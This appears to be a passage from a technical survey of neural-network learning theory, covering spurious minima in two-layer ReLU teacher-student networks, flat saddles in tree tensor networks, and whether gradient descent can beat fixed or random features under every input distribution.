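For k = 6, λ is 0.0047. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and t = 10⁻⁶, the expression is positive unless B exceeds about 8,000. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius 10⁻⁶ than at the candidate point at its centre, so the loss within the ball is lowest at an interior point, which is a local minimum. The loss at the candidate is 0.025 and cannot drop to 0 over that distance, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir had a computer evaluate the bounds with guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

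The minima also exist with more inputs, since the student can give the extra inputs zero weight. They remain when the teacher changes slightly, so its weight vectors need not be exactly perpendicular or equal in length. Random weight vectors in a high-dimensional space come close to meeting both conditions, so almost all random teachers of these sizes have spurious minima if there are enough inputs.

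At the minimum for k = 6, if the teacher's weight vectors are the six coordinate axes, five student units nearly match five teacher units, each with a weight of 0.99 on its own axis. The sixth student unit has a weight of −0.60 on the remaining axis, so it points roughly the wrong way. The other five compensate with a weight of 0.31 each on that axis, which brings the total to about 0.94, close to the teacher's 1.

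Safran and Shamir also measured how often training ends in such a minimum by running gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting points for each combination of sizes.

| Teacher units | Runs stuck, student of equal size | Average loss when stuck | Runs stuck, one extra student unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
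| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | Not tested |

With two or more extra units, no run got stuck in any combination of up to 20 units. But the last column rises so steeply that two extra units may not be enough for larger teachers.

Training often fails, but the remaining error is small. Always predicting the teacher's mean output gives a loss of about 1.02 for k = 6 and 3.4 for k = 20, so a student stuck at 0.025 (k = 6) or 0.033 (k = 20) fails to explain only about 2.5% or 1% of the variation in the labels. Restarting also helps at these sizes. Even for k = 20, the probability that at least one of 50 runs fits perfectly is above 90%, but restarts become useless if the failure rate keeps approaching 100% as k grows.

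### How extra units turn minima into saddles

In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) explain why one or two extra units make such a difference. They use the same orthonormal teacher, with as many inputs as teacher units. They note that hardness results for distribution-free learning gave researchers a further reason to assume realisable data.

Arjevani and Field's method relies on symmetry. Renumbering the teacher's axes and the student's units does not change the loss, and the spurious minima keep much of this symmetry. In the minimum for k = 6, five of the six units play the same role, so the 36 weights take only five different values. A minimum of this type still has only five different values at k = 100, where there are 10,000 weights. Arjevani and Field can therefore calculate the loss and its curvature for a family of minima at once,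 as a series in powers of 1/√k.

In one family, all student units play the same role. Without extra units, the loss curves upwards in every direction. With one extra unit, the curvature in k − 1 directions becomes

¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

for large k, so every minimum in the family turns into a saddle. The loss at the point itself hardly changes. This is a weak escape route, because the largest curvatures at the same point grow in proportion to k and force gradient descent to take small steps.

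The family of minima with one unit singled out takes more extra units to remove. These minima exist for k ≥ 6 if the student has no extra units and for k ≥ 8 if it has one. With two extra units, they all become saddles. The threshold of k = 8 agrees with the experiments, where the smallest teacher that trapped a student with one extra unit had eight units. In general, less symmetric minima need more extra units to become saddles.

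### A minimum that survives any number of extra units

Safran and Shamir suspected that a sufficiently large student would have no spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, for some teachers, students have spurious minima however large they are. Their example teacher has two inputs and three ReLUs with output weights of 1. The ReLUs' weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. Every student of this teacher with at least three units has a spurious minimum.

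For a student with three units, the minimum is at about 320°, 190° and 65°, with output weights of 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 if we scale the hidden weight vectors to length 1. The formula for products of ReLUs on Gaussian inputs gives a loss of about 0.0042, which is 1.7% of the loss from always predicting the average label, so this student also fits the labels closely. Zimmermann and colleagues used a method similar to Safran and Shamir's to prove that the minimum exists, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

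To extend the result to larger students, they replace the unit at 65° with several copies that split its output weight. The student still computes the same function, so the copies can lower the loss only by moving apart. Two copies that turn slightly in opposite directions act, after rescaling, like the original unit plus a small positive bump along its boundary, where its weighted sum is near 0. The bump lowers the loss only if the student's output there is too low on average, and at this minimum it is too high. The student's outputs on the two boundary inputs of length 1 add up to 2.11, compared with 2.00 for the teacher. Moving the copies slightly apart therefore raises the loss, however many there are.

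By contrast, an extra unit with an output weight of 0 can change direction without changing the loss. Once its output correlates with the remaining error, changing its output weight can lower the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with three or more inputs, any local minimum with such a unit is a perfect fit. This is false with one input, as the first example shows, because the unit can then only point left or right.

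A student with more units does not necessarily have more directions. With two inputs, if the gradient is zero and all of the student's output weights are positive, the student has at most twice as many different directions as the teacher has units. For the teacher above, such a student with 1,000 units would have at most six directions. The theorem does not cover how often training reaches the spurious minimum, so extra units could still make that rarer.

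### What a skip connection changes

A skip connection lets the input bypass some of the units. In the version that Zimmermann and colleagues study, it adds a trainable linear function b·x to the network's output. This removes the minimum just described, and the angles show why. The student's units point almost exactly opposite to the teacher's: 320° is 10 degrees from the reverse of 150°, 190° is 10 degrees from the reverse of 0°, and 65° is 5 degrees from the reverse of 240°. A reversed ReLU differs from the original only by a linear function, since

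max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z.

With a skip connection, b can supply the missing linear function. A perfect fit then only requires turning the student's units by 5 or 10 degrees and adjusting their output weights.

Without one, the student's units have to produce the linear part themselves. Because max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, the loss is the sum of two terms. The first compares the absolute-value parts of the two networks, and the second is

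⅛·|s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)|²,

where the sᵢ are the student's output weights, the wᵢ its directions and the vⱼ the teacher's directions. Three exactly reversed units with output weights of 1 would make the first term 0 but the second 0.13, about thirty times the loss at the spurious minimum. At that minimum, the angles and the uneven output weights keep both terms small. A trained skip connection removes the second term entirely.

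The general theorem covers teachers with positive output weights whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, for any number of inputs. If teacher and student both have a skip connection and the student has at least as many units as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights is a perfect fit. The teacher's skip connection can be zero, so the theorem also covers ordinary ReLU teachers. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the weight vectors do not need to lie in a plane. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent reaches a perfect fit or how long it would take.

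### As many hidden units as examples

On a finite training set, a wide enough student avoids all these difficulties. Livni and colleagues point out that with at least as many hidden units as examples, we can usually fix the hidden weights at random values and train only the output weights. For any convex loss, such as the squared error, the remaining problem is convex and has no spurious minima.

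For example, suppose the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have the labels 1, 1 and 0, and the three hidden units have the weights (1, −½), (−½, 1) and (1, 1).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | ½ | ½ | 2 | 0 |

The output weights must solve three linear equations in three unknowns, and the solution is 2, 2 and −1. The method works whenever the rows of hidden outputs are linearly independent, as they typically are when the hidden weights are random.

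A perfect fit obtained this way is a poor guide to new inputs. Livni and colleagues expect that networks of this size "will overfit in any reasonable scenario". Parities give an extreme example. If a network has N hidden units whose weights are fixed without looking at the labels, it computes a combination of N fixed functions, whatever output weights we choose. The 2ⁿ parities of n bits are uncorrelated with one another, so these functions can account for at most N/2ⁿ of a parity's variation, averaged over all parities. For 100 bits and a million hidden units, this share is about 10⁻²⁴, so the network can fit a million examples perfectly and still predict new labels no better than chance.

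Livni and colleagues suggest that between the two extremes, training gets gradually easier as the student grows. Their experiment in which larger students trained faster supports this. With more than 480 examples, even the largest student was too small for the argument about random hidden weights to apply, so the speed-up must then have another cause.

### Hard targets without bad minima

If spurious minima were the main obstacle, a network without them should be easy to train. Furman and colleagues (September 2026) disprove this with tree tensor networks, whose units multiply their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The data enter at the leaves of a tree. In a simple version, each node receives two pairs of numbers, (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), and passes on a new pair. Each entry of the new pair is a weighted sum of the four products aᵢbⱼ, so the node has eight trainable weights. If (1,0) represents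 the bit 0 and (0,1) represents the bit 1, a node can compute any function of two bits. XOR, for example, is

(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀).

A tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits. A node can also ignore an input, so other weights give the parity of any subset of the bits. The networks can therefore compute a class of functions that, by the statistical query argument, gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps.

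Furman and colleagues nevertheless prove that for every realisable target, every local minimum with minimum norm is a perfect fit. Weights have minimum norm if no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. The theorem does not cover the first example, whose network contains a ReLU, but the spurious minimum there illustrates what the condition excludes, because a = −1 and o = 0 computes the same function as the smaller weights a = o = 0. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps preserves minimum norm if the starting weights have it, and a penalty on the sum of squares drives other weights towards it. Even without this condition, any weights that do not fit perfectly are connected to weights with a lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases.

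This theorem requires realisability. If the target lies outside the class, even simple tree tensor networks can have spurious minima of minimum norm. Assuming a perfect fit therefore improves the loss surface here, but gradient descent still cannot learn the whole class efficiently.

The difficulty may instead come from very flat saddles. Suppose that all the weights in the parity tree are ½. Every node then passes on (½, ½), so the output is the same for all inputs. The gradient is zero at this point. To move towards a perfect fit, we can change each weight to ½(1 + t) where the XOR node has a 1, and to ½(1 − t) where it has a 0. Each node then multiplies the signal by t, and half the squared error, averaged over both outputs, is

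⅛(1 − tⁿ⁻¹)².

At t = 1 the fit is perfect. For n = 64 and t = ½, every weight has moved halfway to its final value, but the loss has fallen from 0.125 by less than 3 × 10⁻²⁰. In double-precision arithmetic, it still rounds to 0.125.

Furman and colleagues prove that within a small distance r of the saddle, the loss falls by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1) in any direction. The saddle therefore has order at least n/2. It is this flat because many nodes must change together before the output carries any information about the parity. More generally, they find a path down from each such saddle, and the path's order depends on how many connected nodes must change at once. The network may therefore avoid the flattest saddles if it can learn the target in small stages.

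Furman and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that such saddles cause the hardness. Their bound describes one point on the loss surface for one parity, and training might never come near it. But the theorem about minima and the statistical query bound together show that a loss surface can lack bad minima of minimum norm even when gradient descent cannot learn the class efficiently. Shamir's periodic targets on Gaussian inputs led to a similar conclusion, because their loss has no spurious minima but is almost completely flat.

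Conversely, a target with spurious minima can still be easy to learn. Gradient descent gets trapped in 94% of runs on the orthonormal teacher with 20 units, but the teacher's output weights are positive, so the algorithms of October 2026 learn it in polynomial time. To prove that gradient descent succeeds quickly, we also need to know how flat the saddles are. According to Furman and colleagues, guarantees of escape in polynomial time exist only for saddles of order 1, where the loss has negative curvature in some direction.

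## What gradient descent can learn under every input distribution

The distribution-free lower bounds apply to classes that contain every network of a given kind and size. Gradient descent may still learn narrower classes of functions from realisable data under every input distribution. The simplest such classes come from linear prediction, where training is convex. In 2025 and 2026, theorists studied whether a network trained by gradient descent can do much better than linear prediction if it must succeed under every input distribution.

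### Fixed and random features

A feature map φ turns each input x into a list of d numbers, and a linear predictor outputs the sign of w·φ(x). Training adjusts only the weights w. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest d for which one feature map can represent every function in the class exactly, with a different w for each function.

Take functions of two bits with labels 1 and −1. The three features 1, x₁ and x₂ are enough for the 14 functions that a threshold unit can compute, and adding x₁x₂ gives XOR and its negation as well. No other choice of three features could represent all 16 functions. Any four vectors in three dimensions satisfy an equation

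c₁φ(00) + c₂φ(01) + c₃φ(10) + c₄φ(11) = 0

in which at least one cᵢ is not 0. Consider a function whose label on each input has the same sign as that input's coefficient. If some w represented it, taking the product of w with both sides would give a positive number on the left and 0 on the right. So the class of all 16 functions has dimension complexity 4.

Because learning does not require an exact representation, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, define a version with random features. We draw the feature map at random before training, for instance by fixing random hidden weights in a network. For every function in the class and every input distribution, the best w must have an expected error of at most ε.

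Approximating functions with random features can require far fewer features than representing them exactly. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of functions of n bits for which about n⁴/ε random features are enough, while an exact representation needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features for some constant c > 0. An exact representation must be correct on every input, however rare, whereas random features may fail on a small share of inputs, which may differ from draw to draw.

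### From gradient descent to random features

Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related linear method predicts better than chance. This method's features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights.

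Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, state a stronger result. Suppose that mini-batch gradient descent trains a model with p parameters for T steps and reaches a small error for every function in a class and every input distribution. Each step computes the gradient on each of b new examples, clips every entry to the range from −1 to 1, averages the clipped gradients, and rounds the average to a multiple of c. According to the theorem, if a function is drawn from the class using any probability distribution over its members, a linear combination of random features very probably approximates it under every input distribution. The number of features is polynomial in T, p and 1/c.

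The theorem requires bc² to be at least a constant times log(Tp/δ), where δ is a small additional error. With a million parameters (p), 1,000 steps (T), c = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the batch size b must be at least about 250,000. Some such condition is necessary because, if c is below 1/(8b), gradient descent on a specially designed model can learn parities, which have no small representation by random features.

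The proof has four steps:

1. Gradient descent becomes a statistical query algorithm, which sees only approximate averages over the data. Each of the p gradient entries in each of the T steps is one query, so Tp queries with tolerance c/8 are enough.
2. A class with an efficient statistical query learner cannot contain many functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Let D be the largest number of such functions under any input distribution. The standard lower bound on queries implies that D is at most about 128·Tp/c².
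3. If D is small, a randomly drawn function g from the class often has some correlation with the target f. To predict f(z), we can take one labelled example (x, f(x)) and output g(z)·g(x)·f(x), which reverses g if it is wrong on x. If g agrees with f on 60% of inputs, this prediction is correct with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The same holds if g agrees on only 40%. In general, Karchmer and Malach obtain an advantage over chance of order 1/D⁸, for at least a share of order 1/D⁸ of the random draws.
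4. Boosting needs about D¹⁶ of these weak predictors to produce an accurate one, and finding each takes about D⁸ draws, so the total is about D²⁴.

For the numbers above, this gives about 10³⁶³ features, so the bound is polynomial but has no practical use.

The published proof also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 fixes an input distribution and shows that most targets work for it. But boosting repeatedly shifts the distribution towards inputs that the current combination gets wrong, so its distributions depend on the target. This matters even for a simple class on 1,000 inputs, where each function is 1 on a single input and −1 on all others. D is only 5 for this class. Suppose the target is 1 on input a, and the distribution gives a probability ½ and divides the rest equally among the other inputs. Every other function in the class then agrees with the target with probability 0.4995,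 so even after reversal it is right only 50.05% of the time. With more inputs, the advantage shrinks towards zero while D stays at 5. The theorem about gradient descent may still be true, but this part of the proof needs a different argument.

### The open question and Patel's answer

Classes with low dimension complexity are easy to learn with statistical queries, according to an earlier result cited in Vitaly Feldman's *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016). In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (2026), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether, conversely, a class must have low dimension complexity if a statistical query algorithm, or gradient descent on an ordinary network, learns it under every input distribution.

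*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the precise statements. For an algorithm that makes q queries with tolerance τ, the question is whether the dimension complexity is at most a constant times q/τ². For a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters, trained by T steps of stochastic gradient descent, the proposed bound is a constant times TS.

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered the question about statistical queries in the negative. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits each. A function in the class applies one conjunction, an AND of bits or negated bits, to each block, and outputs 1 if at least one conjunction is true and −1 otherwise. For m = 2 the input has eight bits, and one member of the class is

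(x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₆ AND x₇).

The learner knows where the blocks are, but not which bits the conjunctions use.

The lower bound on the number of features comes from a theorem about matrices. If d features represent the class, the table of all values w·φ(x), with a row for each function and a column for each input, is a product of two matrices with inner dimension d, so its rank is at most d. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov had proved that every matrix whose entries have the same signs as those of a particular table has rank at least 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0. Up to a reversal of all signs, the rows of that table are functions in Patel's class, so the class has dimension complexity at least 2^(cm).

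To learn the class, Patel first looks for a weak predictor. If one label is clearly more common than the other, a constant predictor is enough. Otherwise, the label is 1 on at least nearly half of the inputs, so one of the m conjunctions is true with probability at least 1/(3m). This conjunction matches the label on every input where it is true and on every input labelled −1, so it agrees with the label with probability at least ½ + 1/(5m), or 52% for m = 10.

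The algorithm looks for such a conjunction in each block separately. The data are realisable for the whole class, but not for a conjunction on a single block, because other blocks can also make the label 1. Patel therefore needs an agnostic learner. A 2025 algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Lisheng Ren learns conjunctions of k bits agnostically in time 2 to the power k^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With k = m², this is about 2 to the power m^(2/3). Boosting then produces an accurate predictor in similar time.

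Neither bound is polynomial in the number of bits, m³. To get a polynomial-time learner, Patel lets the functions depend on only about (log n)^4.5 of n input bits. Learning then takes polynomially many queries, but the dimension complexity still grows faster than any polynomial in n. The functions use about (log n)^1.5 conjunctions, more than the log n halfspaces at which the K-SAT lower bound begins. The two results do not conflict, because Patel's conjunctions use separate, known blocks that contain very few of the inputs.

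### A ReLU network that learns the same class

In October 2026, Barzilai proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that gradient-based training of a ReLU network can also learn Patel's class. The network has one hidden layer, divided into m groups of J units. Each unit receives only the bits of its own block and their negations, and one output unit adds up the results.

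Training has two stages. In the first, the algorithm takes a single step on the hidden weights and thresholds, using a batch of examples. While computing the gradient, it adds independent Gaussian noise to every unit's threshold term for every example. It then changes each hidden parameter by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, however small the derivative is, and leaves it unchanged if the derivative is 0. In the second stage, stochastic gradient descent trains only the output weights while the hidden layer stays fixed, which is a convex problem.

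The proof relies on units whose noise happens to be large on a few positive examples and small on all others. Such a unit is active only on those few examples, so the first step adds 1 to its weight for every bit or negated bit that equals 1 in at least one of them. Suppose the block has four bits, the conjunction is x₁ AND NOT x₃, and the unit is active on 1100 and 1001. Of the four bits and their four negations, only NOT x₁ and x₃ are 0 in both examples, so the other six weights increase by 1. If we ignore the small initial weights, the new weighted sums are as follows.

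| Input | Parts of the conjunction violated | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | 4 |
| 1111 | 1 | 3 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2 |

The unit now counts violations. In general, with only a few examples, the count also includes some extra bits that happened to be 0 in all of them. Barzilai shows that for any input distribution, about m²/r suitable examples are enough to ensure that the count rarely exceeds a chosen cutoff r when the conjunction is true. By combining many such units with different thresholds, the output layer can approximate a function that is 1 if the conjunction holds and close to 0 otherwise.

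Both small and large values of r require many units. When r is small, a unit must respond to exactly the right set of many examples, and the network needs a number of units exponential in m²/r to contain one by chance. When r is large, the output layer must approximate a polynomial of degree about √r, which takes a number of units exponential in √r. (Both exponents omit logarithmic factors.) The exponents are equal at r = m^(4/3), where each is m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, r is 10,000 and both exponents are 100.

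For a target error ε, the total training time is at most

exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)) for some constant C,

compared with at least 2^(cm) fixed features. By choosing m to suit a time budget R, Barzilai obtains a class that the network learns within time R but whose dimension complexity is at least R to a power proportional to (log R)^(1/3). No polynomial in the training time can therefore bound the dimension complexity. The advantage appears only at enormous sizes, however. If we set C = c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the training time drops below 2ᵐ only when m exceeds about 700 million, and the input has m³ bits.

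### Why the results are compatible

Karchmer and Malach's theorem, as stated, concerns approximating most functions in a class. Patel and Barzilai show that the number of features needed to represent every function exactly is much larger than the learning time. Both results can hold for the same class. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, the functions are built, like Patel's, from conjunctions on separate sets of bits, and random features approximate them with exponentially fewer dimensions than an exact representation needs. The 2026 results therefore leave open whether a linear method with random features could learn Patel's class about as fast as the network does.

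Barzilai's training procedure also falls outside the conditions of the 2025 theorem. Its second stage uses one example per step (b = 1), so the condition on bc² would require c > 1, which the theorem does not allow. In the first stage, the derivatives that matter come from a few examples in a large batch and are very small. Rounding at the precision required by the theorem could set them to zero, whereas taking their signs turns them into full steps.

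### How natural the network is

Feldman and colleagues asked only about benign networks, which excludes networks designed to imitate other algorithms. Barzilai's network is much closer to ordinary practice than those imitating networks. It uses ReLUs, a standard loss and random starting weights, and its settings depend only on m and ε. Theoretical work on feature learning often uses two training stages and added noise.

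But the design also provides help that ordinary training does not. The network's connections match the blocks of the target function, so training doesn't have to determine which bits belong together. The noise makes individual units respond to small sets of examples, and the hidden layer is wide enough to contain units for the right sets by chance. This resembles a search through small subsets of the batch more than it resembles the usual training, which gradually adjusts all weights using an average gradient.

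The result therefore refutes the general claim that natural gradient-based training cannot beat fixed features by more than a polynomial factor under every input distribution. It does not settle the precise version of the claim, which concerns a fully connected network trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai also leaves open whether training without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

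For that version, Zhang and colleagues used VALG, their AI system for learning theory, to prove the proposed bound in a narrow case. This case requires a network with one hidden layer and no thresholds, n inputs that each equal 1 or −1, targets that change sign when all inputs do, and an expected error below 1/(2(n + 1)). Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference between the network's outputs at x and −x is a linear function of x. Zhang and colleagues deduce that the n inputs are sufficient features, so under these restrictions gradient descent can learn only classes that a single threshold unit can represent.
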